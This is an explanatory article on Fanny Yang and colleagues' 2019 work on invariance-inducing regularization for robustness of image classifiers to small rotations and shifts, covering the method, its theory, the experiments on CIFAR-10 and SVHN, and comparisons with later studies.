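# Fanny Yang's work on invariance regularization and spatial robustness

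## What spatial robustness is and what the 2019 paper asked

An image classifier is spatially robust if it still labels a picture correctly after the picture is rotated by a few degrees or shifted by a few pixels. Standard neural networks have very little spatial robustness. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) proposed changing only the network's training, by adding a penalty that grows when its output for an image differs from its output for a rotated or shifted copy. By their account, the penalty removes about a fifth of the remaining errors on worst-case copies of images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and networks trained this way beat architectures that other researchers had designed to handle rotation and translation. On SVHN, a collection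 of house numbers, accuracy on ordinary images rose too. They also proved that, under certain conditions, this kind of robustness does not reduce accuracy on ordinary images in the infinite-data limit, the idealized case in which the true distribution of the data is known.

Fanny Yang studies the statistics of machine learning, particularly how well models perform when new data differ from their training data. She wrote the 2019 paper while at Stanford and ETH Zurich, with two co-authors at ETH Zurich. By October 2023 she was an assistant professor of computer science at ETH Zurich, according to EPFL's notice for her talk, *Surprising failures of standard practices in ML* (2023).

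### From pixels to accuracy

A classifier receives a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. The classifier is a neural network, written f, that turns these numbers into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

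Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how bad an answer is. Yang and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a truck. Training adjusts the network's weights in many small steps to reduce the average loss over the training images.

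Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the trained network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly in every shifted and rotated version tested. Yang and colleagues tested a grid of 775 versions of each image, combining five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, with shifts of up to 3 pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees. They also tried a finer grid of 7,500 versions on some of their networks. It lowered the scores only slightly, which suggests that the coarse grid misses few failures within the range.

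### How small rotations defeat standard networks

The work grew out of an MIT study by Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), which tested near state-of-the-art classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and ImageNet (larger photographs in many classes). They rotated the test images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width, choosing the rotation and shift either at random or by searching a grid for a combination that the network misclassified.

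| Dataset | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under a random rotation and shift | Under the worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |

The random column matters even if no attacker would bother to tilt a photograph, because a badly held camera can tilt it by accident. On CIFAR-10, a random change of this size lowered the network's accuracy by more than thirty percentage points. Rotation was more harmful than shifting on that dataset. Accuracy was 66.17% under the worst shift alone and 24.71% under the worst rotation alone.

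Engstrom and colleagues tested whether the network fails because rotating an image pushes its corners out of the frame and loses information. They surrounded the images with a black border wide enough that nothing was cut off, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 still dropped from 91.81% to 6.55%.

Yang and colleagues found the same collapse in their own baseline, a ResNet-32, a common type of network with 32 layers. On CIFAR-10, its natural accuracy was 92.11% and its robust accuracy was 9.52%. Its training had included mirror images and random shifts of up to 4 pixels, so it had been trained on larger shifts than any in the test. They show one picture that such a network labels correctly at most angles but labels "airplane" at one angle.

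### Three parameters against thousands

Most earlier research on adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make a classifier err, dealt with pixel perturbations. In this setting, the attacker may change every pixel value as long as the ℓp distance between the original image x and the altered image x′ is at most some small ε. In a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker can change 3,072 values.

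A rotation with a shift has three. With the centre of the image as the origin, an angle θ and shifts δu and δv send the pixel at position (u, v) to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

and these three values fix the whole new image, apart from the blending of neighbouring pixels where the new positions fall between grid points. Three parameters are few enough for an exhaustive search. Over 3,072 numbers a search of that kind is hopeless, since even two options per number would give 2 to the power 3,072 combinations.

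Researchers who attack pixels compute which small change raises the loss fastest, take a step that way, and repeat. This gradient search works badly for rotations and shifts. In the experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, it lowered the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only to 62.69%, while a grid search lowered it to 2.80%, and drawing ten random transformations and keeping the worst lowered it to 20.13%. Their plots of the loss against angle and shift showed many low peaks, on which a gradient search gets stuck.

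Training a network against pixel perturbations does not protect it against spatial ones either. A slight rotation looks harmless to a person but moves every edge in the picture, so a pixel just inside a white shape may turn black, which is a huge change by the ℓp measure. A CIFAR-10 network that Engstrom and colleagues had trained against pixel perturbations had 6.02% accuracy on the grid, hardly better than the standard network. On MNIST, the network trained this way did far worse than the standard one, with 1.20% accuracy compared with 26.02%.

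### Existing remedies

The oldest remedy is data augmentation, which means training on randomly transformed copies of the training images. The network sees tilted dogs labeled "dog" and should learn that tilt is irrelevant. How much this helps depends on the dataset. Engstrom and colleagues used it to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2.80% to 58.90%. On ImageNet, robust accuracy rose only from 31.42% to 32.90%, and natural accuracy fell by ten points.

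Adversarial training replaces the random copy of each image with the worst one: at each step, the network is updated on the transformation that currently gives the highest loss. A full grid search at every step would take far too long, so Engstrom and colleagues used worst-of-k with k = 10, which draws ten random transformations and keeps the one with the highest loss. Robust accuracy reached 69.17% on CIFAR-10 and 52.76% on ImageNet, and natural accuracy on ImageNet stayed about the same. Training took roughly six times as long.

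Equivariant networks build the symmetry into the architecture. An ordinary convolutional layer slides the same small filter across the whole image, so when the image shifts, the layer's features shift with it. This predictable change is called equivariance. Some later designs also apply each filter in several orientations, so rotating the image rotates and reorders the features but does not otherwise change them. A final layer that ignores position and order then gives the same output for every shifted or rotated version of the image. The designer has to know the symmetry in advance and work out its mathematics, whereas augmentation requires only a way to produce altered images. These architectures had improved natural accuracy, but Yang and colleagues noted that earlier tests had mostly used random transformations. Nobody had established how much the designs help against worst-case transformations.

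### Why not every rotation

Equivariant designs usually aim at a whole group of transformations, such as all rotations. A picture's orbit is the set of all images you can get by rotating and shifting it by any amount, and a classifier that is invariant on the orbit gives all of them the same output.

That is right for some problems. The energy of a molecule does not change when the molecule rotates, which Nordenfors and Flinth (2025) give as an example of a symmetry known before training. But it is wrong for digits, because a 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9. The two share an orbit, so a classifier that ignores every rotation must give both the same label. If sixes and nines are equally common, it can be right on at most half of them, however much training data it has.

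Yang and colleagues therefore required invariance only within a smaller transformation set, which contains all versions of one image that occur in the data and differ only by small rotations or shifts. They gave two reasons for not using the full orbit. Large transformations rarely occur in nature (their example is an upside-down tower), and a classifier usually needs to withstand only changes that would not mislead a person. They write G^z for the set belonging to an image z, and they call a classifier f invariant if f(x) = f(x′) whenever x and x′ lie in the same set. For example, a 6 that leans 20 degrees is in the same set as the upright 6, but the 9 is not.

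They also assumed that each image belongs to exactly one set. If every image instead had to share its output with all images within 30 degrees of it, a 6 and a 9 would have to share an output, because a chain of six 30-degree rotations leads from one to the other. With separate sets, this chain breaks because the data contain few house numbers lying on their side.

The definition is harder to apply exactly, because nobody knows where in its transformation set a given photograph lies. Suppose the pictures of some digit lean anywhere from 15 degrees left to 15 degrees right. To cover this range from any starting picture, a search must extend 30 degrees in both directions. If the picture already leans 15 degrees right, the search will reach 45 degrees right. The search therefore covers at least the transformation set and often more, which makes the practical test somewhat stricter than the definition.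 To set the range, Yang and colleagues suggested finding the angles over which people take about the same time to label a picture correctly.

### Two datasets and three questions

The main experiments use two collections of small colour images that differ in how much the angles of their objects vary. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of everyday objects and animals, such as ships and dogs, most of them upright. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of digits from photographs of buildings, which already lean at varied angles. Rotating a digit by at most 30 degrees does not turn it into another digit, so the correct label stays the same throughout the test. The natural variety in SVHN does not by itself protect a standard network, whose accuracy fell from 95.48% to 18.85% in the experiments by Yang and colleagues.

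They used these data to test how far augmentation and penalties can raise the spatial robustness of common networks, and how the penalty compares, on small transformations, with specialized architectures designed for invariance under a whole group. Rotations and shifts suit the second comparison unusually well because researchers have had some success building these symmetries into networks, while nothing similar exists for pixel perturbations.

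The theoretical question was whether making a classifier robust must reduce its accuracy. The natural loss is the expected loss on untransformed images from the true distribution, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where X is the image and Y its label. The robust loss instead averages the highest loss over each image's transformation set, E[sup ℓ(f(x′), Y)] with x′ ranging over G^X. Robustness reduces accuracy if minimizing the robust loss forces the natural loss above its own minimum. For pixel perturbations, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues had constructed a case in which this happens even with unlimited data. Yang and colleagues suspected that rotations and shifts are different because they form a group and so sort images into separate families, which pixel perturbations in general do not.

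## How the penalty for changing predictions works

Training for spatial robustness aims to make the robust loss small:

L_rob(f) = E[ sup ℓ(f(x′), Y) ], with x′ ranging over G^X.

The supremum (sup) is the highest cross-entropy loss ℓ over all copies in the transformation set G^X, and E is the average over all images X and their labels Y.

Minimizing the robust loss takes an inner search for the worst copy and an outer adjustment of the weights. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training against pixel perturbations in this min-max form, which they trace to the statistician Abraham Wald. Yang and colleagues add a penalty because real training works from a finite sample and can stop far from the best network. The penalty would be unnecessary if training could find the true minimum. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow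 (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, gave another reason, which is that adversarial training trains the network to give a picture and its altered copy the same label, but not to treat the copy as more like that picture than like any other picture of the same class.

The penalized objective comes in two versions:

L_nat(f; R, λ) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) + λ R(f, X, Y) ]

L_rob(f; R, λ) = E[ sup ℓ(f(x′), Y) + λ R(f, X, Y) ]

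R is the invariance penalty, and λ is a positive number, fixed before training, that sets the penalty's weight. The versions differ only in whether the loss comes from the original image or its worst copy.

### Ways to measure the change

Suppose the logits for cat, dog and truck are 2, 1 and 0 on an upright cat and 1, 2 and 0 on a tilted copy. The probability of "cat" falls from 67% to 24%, and the loss rises from 0.41 to 1.41. The squared ℓ2 distance adds up the squared differences between the logits, which gives 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares probabilities instead. If p is the list of class probabilities for the original and p′ the list for the copy, it is

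D_KL(p′, p) = Σ p′_c ln(p′_c / p_c),

summed over the classes c. It is zero when the two lists agree, and 0.42 for the cat.

A penalty also needs a rule for choosing the copy. The last column of the table assumes that the tilted cat is the worst copy by every measure.

| Penalty | Copy used | Quantity measured | Value for the cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| R_AT | Highest loss | Loss on the copy minus loss on the original | 1.00 |
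| R_ℓ2 | Largest squared distance | Squared ℓ2 distance between logits | 2.00 |
| R_KL | Largest KL divergence | KL divergence between probabilities | 0.42 |
| R_ALP | Highest loss | Squared ℓ2 distance between logits | 2.00 |
| R_KL-C | Highest loss | KL divergence between probabilities | 0.42 |
| R_h-DA | One or more random draws | Average of either distance | Depends on the draw |

The choice of copy matters when the network is unsure about the original. Say the correct label is "cat", and the network gives it a probability of 40% on the original, 30% on one copy and 90% on another. A search for the highest loss picks the 30% copy, where the prediction has changed little. A search for the largest change picks the 90% copy, even though the network's prediction is better there than on the original.

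R_AT is the loosest of these measures because it depends only on the probability of the correct class. If that probability stays at 60% while dog falls from 30% to 10% and truck rises from 10% to 30%, R_AT is zero but the KL divergence is 0.22. R_AT also requires labelled pictures, unlike R_ℓ2 and R_KL.

### Older methods as special cases

Putting R_AT into the natural-loss objective with λ = 1 gives

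ℓ(f(X), Y) + [ sup ℓ(f(x′), Y) − ℓ(f(X), Y) ] = sup ℓ(f(x′), Y).

With λ = 1, the natural loss cancels, leaving plain adversarial training. With λ = ½, the result is the average of the natural and worst-case losses. Kannan and colleagues trained on such an equal mixture because it helped keep accuracy on unaltered images.

The natural-loss objective with R_KL corresponds closely to TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). They designed TRADES for pixel perturbations and split a classifier's robust errors into two kinds: images that it mislabels without any perturbation, and images that it labels correctly but that lie so close to the decision boundary that a small perturbation can change the label. The ordinary loss reduces the first kind of error, and the penalty reduces the second by pushing the boundary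 away from the images. The correspondence is not exact because they write the penalty as a cross-entropy between the two predictions, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of one prediction (a measure of how evenly it spreads over the classes). Their λ also divides the penalty, so it is the inverse of the λ used here.

Adversarial logit pairing, the method of Kannan and colleagues, finds the copy with the highest loss and penalizes the squared distance between its logits and those of the original. This penalty, R_ALP, is added to a loss on both images. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under pixel attacks on ImageNet, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) used their own attack to reduce the accuracy of a network trained this way to 0.6%. A weak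 search can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is. This is less likely with rotations and shifts, because a grid can cover nearly the whole range.

Heinze-Deml, one of the three co-authors of the 2019 paper, had worked on a precursor with Meinshausen. Their 2017 paper, *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, groups training images that share a class and an identity, such as several photographs of one person or several altered versions of one original, and penalizes the variance of the logits within each group. For a group of two, the variance of a logit is a quarter of the squared difference, so this is the squared ℓ2 penalty up to a constant factor. The variance penalty averages over the copies in the data instead of searching for the worst one, but it needs no formula for the change, so it can cover differences in posture, clothing and light between photographs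 of the same person all at once.

### One training step

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, each step starts with 64 original images, some mirrored at random. The program uses one of three methods to choose a rotation of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels for each image.

Random sampling applies a single randomly drawn transformation. Worst-of-10 draws ten and keeps the one with the highest loss or, in some variants, the highest penalty. This takes ten forward passes and one backward pass, while ordinary training takes one of each, which explains the longer training time that Engstrom and colleagues measured. Ten draws can miss the transformations that fool the network if these are rare. If 5% of the possible transformations fool it, the chance that at least one of the ten draws does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If 20% do, the chance is 89%. The image comes up again later in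 training with ten new draws, which may include a transformation that fools the network even if the earlier draws did not.

The third way is a gradient search, which Yang and colleagues call spatial PGD (projected gradient descent). Because the program blends neighbouring pixels smoothly when it rotates an image, it can calculate how the loss changes with the angle and the two shifts. The search starts from a random transformation and takes five steps in the direction that increases the loss, returning to the allowed range if a step leaves it. The step sizes are 0.03 for each shift and 0.3 for the angle, presumably in pixels and degrees, since Engstrom and colleagues used steps of 1% of the range. Five steps would then cover at most 0.15 pixels and 1.5 degrees, so the search would end close to where it started. Spatial PGD still turned out to be a good way to train a network, but the short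 distance it covers would help explain why it is a poor way to attack one.

After choosing a copy, the program computes the objective. For the cat above, with the squared ℓ2 penalty and λ = 0.5, the objective is 0.41 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.41 with the natural loss and 1.41 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.41 with the robust loss. The program then adjusts the weights to lower the average objective over the batch, treating the chosen copy as fixed, as Mądry and colleagues did in adversarial training. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, training ran for 80,000 such steps.

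In the cat example, the penalty pulls the two "cat" logits, 2 and 1, towards each other, regardless of which is better. A network that gave every picture the same output would have a penalty of zero, so the network has to learn to classify from the loss term.

### Why the best robust classifier is invariant

Forcing equal outputs could in principle rule out the classifier with the lowest robust loss. Theorem 1 of the 2019 paper excludes this. Let F be the set of functions that the network can represent, V the set of all invariant functions, and V(R) the set of functions whose penalty is zero on every image that can occur. The theorem has two parts:

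- If F contains all of V, every minimizer of the robust loss is invariant.
- If, in addition, V(R) lies within V, then minimizing either the natural or the robust loss over V(R) also minimizes the robust loss over F.

For example, a transformation set might contain two equally likely images, each with an 80% chance of having label 1 and a 20% chance of having label 0. A classifier gives label 1 a probability of 0.9 on the first image and 0.6 on the second. With natural logarithms, its expected loss is 0.545 on the first image and 0.592 on the second, so its natural loss is the average, 0.568.

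For the robust loss, the worst image depends on the label. When the label is 1, the worst prediction is 0.6, with a loss of 0.511. When the label is 0, the worst prediction is 0.9, with a loss of 2.303. The robust loss is 0.8 × 0.511 + 0.2 × 2.303 = 0.869. If a classifier predicts 0.8 on both images, they have the same loss for either label, so its standard and robust losses are both 0.500.

The general proof follows the same path. Take a classifier whose predicted probabilities vary within some transformation set that has a positive chance of occurring, and let A be the collection of its predictions there. The robust loss picks the worst member of A separately for each label. The result is at least as high as the expected loss of any one member used throughout:

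E[ sup ℓ(a, Y) ] ≥ sup E[ ℓ(a, Y) ], with a ranging over A.

In the example, this means that 0.869 is at least 0.592. Let a* be the single prediction with the lowest expected loss on the set. For cross-entropy, a* consists of the average label frequencies, here 0.8 for label 1, and every other prediction has a higher expected loss. Since A contains at least two different predictions, at least one of them is not a* and has a higher expected loss than a* (0.592 against 0.500). Replacing all the predictions on the set with a* therefore lowers the robust loss. Doing this on every set where the predictions vary produces an invariant classifier, which F contains by assumption, so the original classifier was not optimal.

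For the second part, suppose f is invariant. Then f(x′) = f(X) for every copy x′ in the set, so the highest loss over the set is the loss on X, and L_rob(f) = L_nat(f). Among invariant functions, minimizing one loss therefore minimizes the other, and the first part showed that the robust optimum is one of these functions. In the example, the natural loss also fell, from 0.568 to 0.500, but Theorem 1 does not guarantee this; a second theorem does, under a further condition.

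Low robust loss also differs from high robust accuracy, because the predicted label can stay correct on every copy while the probabilities behind it change. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, tested this by checking how often an image's nearest neighbours, judged by the network's output, were other copies of the same image. On rotated MNIST digits, plain augmentation and a penalty based on cosine similarity both reached a robust accuracy of about 93.5%, but their invariance scores were 58.3% and 29.1%, respectively.

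### Probabilities, not raw scores

Theorem 1 is not quite right as worded. Yang and colleagues define f as the vector of logits, so their invariance means equal logits, but the theorem guarantees only equal probabilities. Adding a constant to all the logits multiplies every term in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 therefore give the same probabilities, and hence the same loss, as 5, 4 and 3. Adding 3 to all the logits of an invariant minimizer of the robust loss, on tilted copies only, gives another minimizer that is not invariant by their definition. This is the present author's own observation. It does not appear in any of the three reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, and one reviewer called the theory "pretty solid".

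This matters little, since the predicted label depends only on the probabilities. However, the logits 2, 1, 0 and 5, 4, 3 give the same probabilities, so the KL penalty between them is zero, while the squared ℓ2 penalty is 27. The squared ℓ2 penalty is therefore stricter than the theorem justifies, though not necessarily worse in practice. Wang and colleagues favoured the squared ℓ2 distance between logits after comparing several penalties, and their results were substantially worse when they applied the penalties to softmax probabilities instead.

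The condition in the second part also needs correcting (again the present author's observation). The proof works if V(R) lies within V and also contains every invariant classifier, which is true for both the squared ℓ2 and the KL penalty. Without the second requirement, the condition would allow a penalty that is zero only for a classifier giving every class the same probability on every image, and the constrained optimum would be useless.

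### What a finite λ leaves over

The theorem concerns functions with a penalty of exactly zero, and nobody knows how to restrict a neural network to those. Yang and colleagues therefore relax the constraint to allow a small penalty, then replace the constraint with a term λR added to the loss. With a finite λ, predictions still vary wherever this lowers the original loss by more than it increases λR.

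In another example with two equally likely images in one set, label 1 has a probability of 90% for one image and 60% for the other. The network gives each image a single score, the log-odds of label 1, and the penalty is the squared difference between the scores. Without a penalty, the natural loss is lowest at predictions of 0.9 and 0.6. With λ = 0.1 the best predictions are about 0.778 and 0.722, and with λ = 1 they are about 0.753 and 0.747. They meet at 0.75 only as λ goes to infinity. In theory, the robust-loss version does not have this gap, because an invariant function already minimizes its loss term and adds no penalty. In practice, it is also affected by an incomplete search, a finite sample and a network that cannot represent every invariant function.

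The objective also averages the penalty over images, whereas the constraint applies to every image. The average can be close to zero even if predictions differ widely between copies of a few unusual images, and a small penalty on the training images does not ensure a small one on new images.

As λ grows, the loss has less influence on training relative to the penalty, so raising λ without limit does not work. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of their penalty from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under pixel attacks rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, but natural accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. For rotations and shifts, Yang and colleagues also saw natural accuracy decline at larger values of λ, but robust accuracy stayed above that of unpenalized training over a wide range.

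## How the penalty compares with adversarial training and with specialized networks

For each training method, Yang and colleagues trained five networks with identical settings and averaged their accuracy. For the networks without a penalty, they also tried 128 images per training step instead of 64 and kept the better result, which slightly favours those networks. The accuracies in the final NeurIPS version differ by less than a percentage point from those in the first version, whose appendix contains several extra tests.

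### How hard the test is

Yang and colleagues checked their usual grid of 775 transformations against the finer one of 7,500. On CIFAR-10, the finer grid lowered robust accuracy from 70.35% to 68.28% for a network with adversarial training, and from 75.89% to 74.58% for a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, one of the penalties. The gap grew from 5.5 to 6.3 percentage points, so the coarse grid does not exaggerate the penalty's benefit.

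A gradient search would have been a misleading test. The appendix compares two CIFAR-10 networks that both used spatial PGD, the gradient search over angle and shifts, to choose copies during training:

| Training | Accuracy under gradient search | Accuracy on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 89.87% | 69.74% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 88.15% | 77.72% |

The penalty raises robust accuracy by eight points when measured with the grid search. With the gradient search alone, it appears to make the network slightly less robust. This is because the gradient search misses most of the transformations that fool either network, and it misses more of them for the network without the penalty.

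### The gain over adversarial training

The final version gives these robust accuracies for a ResNet-32:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.52% | 18.85% |
| Random augmentation | 58.29% | 82.60% |
| Random augmentation with KL penalty | 73.32% | 90.92% |
| Adversarial training, worst-of-10 | 70.97% | 90.35% |
| Worst-of-10 with adversarial logit pairing | 75.67% | 92.04% |
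| Worst-of-10 with KL penalty | 76.61% | 92.71% |
| Worst-of-10 with ℓ2 penalty | 77.06% | 92.55% |
| Spatial PGD with KL penalty on the highest-loss copy | 78.79% | 92.42% |

The "20%" in the paper's abstract is a relative reduction in error. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training has a robust accuracy of 70.97%, which is an error of 29.03%. The ℓ2 penalty lowers that error to 22.94%, a reduction of 6.09 percentage points, or 21% in relative terms. On SVHN, the KL penalty lowers the error from 9.65% to 7.29%, a relative reduction of 24% but only 2.4 percentage points.

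These gains are much larger than the variation between training runs. In the first version, the standard errors on CIFAR-10 were 0.26 points for adversarial training and 0.16 for the ℓ2 penalty. In the appendix's results for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, adversarial training reached 38.21% and adversarial logit pairing 49.30%.

The best CIFAR-10 result, 78.79%, comes from a network trained with spatial PGD, a gradient search, while adversarial training reached 70.97%. Results in the appendix suggest that the different search does not explain this lead by itself, because it helped only in combination with the penalty. Replacing worst-of-10 with spatial PGD raised the result of adversarial logit pairing from 75.90% to 77.80%, but lowered that of adversarial training from 71.17% to 69.74%.

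The choice of penalty matters less than whether one is used. With worst-of-10 and the robust loss, the KL penalty was slightly better on SVHN and the ℓ2 penalty slightly better on CIFAR-10. With the natural loss, KL led on CIFAR-10 by 77.18% to 75.64%. Yang and colleagues found KL better in a large number of settings and suggested that it is more restrictive, because the KL divergence between two probability distributions is never smaller than their squared ℓ2 distance. But their ℓ2 penalty compares logits, whose squared distance is always at least four times the KL divergence. They also tuned λ separately for each penalty, which removes most of the effect of a difference in scale. The reason for KL's small lead is therefore unresolved.

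### Most of the gain without a search

Random augmentation with a KL penalty reached 73.32% on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.97% for adversarial training. It also scored slightly higher on SVHN, with 90.92% to 90.35%. Because it needs no search, it avoids the ten trial passes through the network that worst-of-10 makes for each image.

Random augmentation alone reaches 58.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding the search raises this by about 13 points, adding the KL penalty raises it by 15, and adding both the search and the ℓ2 penalty raises it by 19. Because the gains overlap, the search adds only a few points when the penalty is already in use. Returns also diminish quickly with more random draws per image. In the appendix, robust accuracy with a KL penalty and the natural loss was 73.40% with one draw, 77.34% with ten and 77.52% with twenty.

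This may be the paper's most useful result in practice, since many training programs already apply random transformations. Adding the penalty requires keeping the original image alongside its transformed copy and choosing one number, λ.

### Networks with built-in symmetry

Yang and colleagues compared these methods with three specialized architectures. G-ResNet44 is an equivariant network that applies each filter in four orientations, 90 degrees apart, and in mirror image. A spatial transformer network (STN) uses a small extra network to estimate how the picture should be turned or shifted, then resamples the picture accordingly before classifying it. The equivariant transformer network (ETN) works similarly but uses coordinates in which a transformation such as a rotation becomes a shift.

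| Network | CIFAR-10, standard training | CIFAR-10, random rotations added | SVHN, standard training | SVHN, random rotations added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 9.52% | 58.29% | 18.85% | 82.60% |
| G-ResNet44 | 16.85% | 71.64% | 25.12% | 84.90% |
| ETN | – | – | 13.15% | 84.21% |
| STN | – | – | 36.68% | 79.28% |

The CIFAR-10 entries for ETN and STN are missing because the team could not train either network to more than 86% natural accuracy there.

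Without rotated training images, the specialized networks are almost as fragile as the ordinary one. G-ResNet44 is fragile because its design guarantees exact symmetry only for rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the test rotates images by at most 30 degrees.

With random rotations in training, G-ResNet44 beat the ResNet-32 by 13 points on CIFAR-10, so the architecture helps. Adding an ℓ2 penalty to random augmentation raised the ResNet-32 to 71.60%, about the same as G-ResNet44's 71.64%, and a KL penalty raised it to 73.32%. On SVHN, all the penalized networks scored above 90%, while the best specialized network scored 84.90%.

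However, Yang and colleagues trained the specialized networks without the penalty or the worst-of-10 search, and left combining them to future work. Their results show that an ordinary network with a penalty can match or beat a specialized network with plain augmentation, but not whether the specialized architecture would still help if both networks had the penalty.

The choice of λ also favoured the penalized networks. The team picked the value with the highest robust accuracy on the test set, whereas researchers normally use separate validation images. The effect is probably small, because the penalized networks outperformed the others over a wide range of λ, and with CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, a score near 77% has a sampling error of about 0.4 points. The selection method cannot explain a gap of six points, but it could decide a near-tie such as the one between the ℓ2 penalty and G-ResNet44.

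### A correction that needed the answer

Yang and colleagues also built a two-stage version of the spatial transformer, described in the appendix, which had higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than any penalized network. One ResNet-32, trained on images with known transformations, estimated an image's rotation and shift. A second ResNet-32, trained with random augmentation, then classified the corrected image. Robust accuracy was 83.05% or 84.31%, depending on how the program filled the empty corners of rotated training images.

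These scores depend on information that no deployed system has. The program subtracted the estimated transformation from the true one and applied only the small remainder to the original image. When it instead turned the already rotated picture back, as a real system would have to, robust accuracy was 44.88% or 42.84%, lower than the 58.29% the same classifier achieved with no correction. The estimates of the angle must have been fairly good, or the scores above 80% would have been impossible. Accuracy fell because transforming the picture twice cuts off more of it and adds more padding.

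The pattern was the same on SVHN, with about 90% to 91% when the program used the true transformation and 60% to 65% when it did not. Even the higher figures were below the 92.71% reached with the KL penalty.

### The missing large dataset

One of the three NeurIPS reviewers asked why the experiments did not include a larger dataset such as ImageNet, and called CIFAR-10 and SVHN "two highly specialized datasets" that might bias the results. The reviewer also found the experimental section hard to follow and wanted less about running time and more about why the penalty works.

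CIFAR-100 only partly meets the request, because its images are as small as those of CIFAR-10. The lack of tests on larger images matters most for the penalty on random copies, the method that takes less compute. In the earlier MIT study of spatial robustness, random augmentation barely helped on ImageNet, while worst-of-10 helped a great deal. A penalty on random copies may therefore also achieve less on ImageNet than it did on CIFAR-10.

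### Giving the penalty to the specialized networks

In their 2022 study of such penalties, Wang and colleagues called the 2019 paper probably the closest earlier work and tested the missing combination. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, all based on a ResNet-34, with a squared ℓ2 penalty on the logits. The rotated copy of each image was either always turned by 60 degrees or chosen for having the highest loss among turns of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. All training rotations were clockwise. The table gives the average accuracy over rotations of up to 60 degrees in either direction, followed in brackets by the average over all rotations.

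| Network | Baseline | Penalty, fixed 60° copy | Penalty, highest-loss copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 45.4% (31.2%) | 66.5% (48.1%) | 71.1% (52.8%) |
| Group convolution | 38.5% (26.7%) | 72.2% (54.4%) | 73.8% (55.0%) |
| Spatial transformer | 45.9% (32.1%) | 58.3% (40.2%) | 62.9% (42.7%) |
| ETN | 56.9% (39.5%) | 65.1% (52.6%) | 57.7% (46.1%) |

G-ResNet44, which uses group convolution, was the best network in the table when trained with the penalty, 2.7 points ahead of the ordinary ResNet. So architecture and penalty can complement each other, though the extra gain is small. The two networks that estimate a transformation fell behind the ordinary ResNet once all three were trained with the highest-loss copies and the penalty.

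These are average accuracies, so they cannot confirm the 2019 results on worst-case transformations. The table also reports only the combined effect of the rotated copies and the penalty, not how much each contributes. An earlier version of the study, *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020), separates the two. It reports an average of 63.9% for highest-loss copies without a penalty and 71.1% with one. ETN averaged 63.6%, about the same as highest-loss copies without the penalty. The group-convolution network did poorly in the earlier study, but it had only 18 layers because a 34-layer one ran about a hundred times slower than the other networks.

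The 2020 version also lists the accuracy at each angle. At the five angles from 0 to 60 degrees clockwise, which the augmented networks had seen in training, the penalized ResNet averaged 88.3% and ETN 69.3%. At the four anticlockwise angles, which no network had seen, ETN averaged 56.5%, the penalized ResNet 49.7%, and the ResNet without the penalty 38.2%. The penalty thus gave the ResNet some robustness at new angles, but ETN's built-in symmetry gave more.

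One of the 2022 results seems to contradict those of 2019. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 rotations, Wang and colleagues found that the KL penalty gave a lower worst-case accuracy (46.6%) than plain augmentation (49.0%), while the squared ℓ2 penalty gave a higher one (51.1%). But the KL result varied by 4.5 points over three runs, more than its 2.4-point shortfall. On MNIST digits, the KL penalty scored higher than plain augmentation, 94.5% to 93.6%.

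The experiments also differed in design. In the 2022 test, Wang and colleagues trained networks only on upright images and copies turned by exactly 60 degrees, then tested them on the angles in between. Yang and colleagues drew training angles from the whole test range. Wang and colleagues also applied their penalties to logits instead of probabilities, and reversed the order of the original and the copy in the KL divergence. Their result is a reason to try the squared ℓ2 penalty as well, but weak evidence against KL as the 2019 paper used it.

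### Training and architecture since 2025

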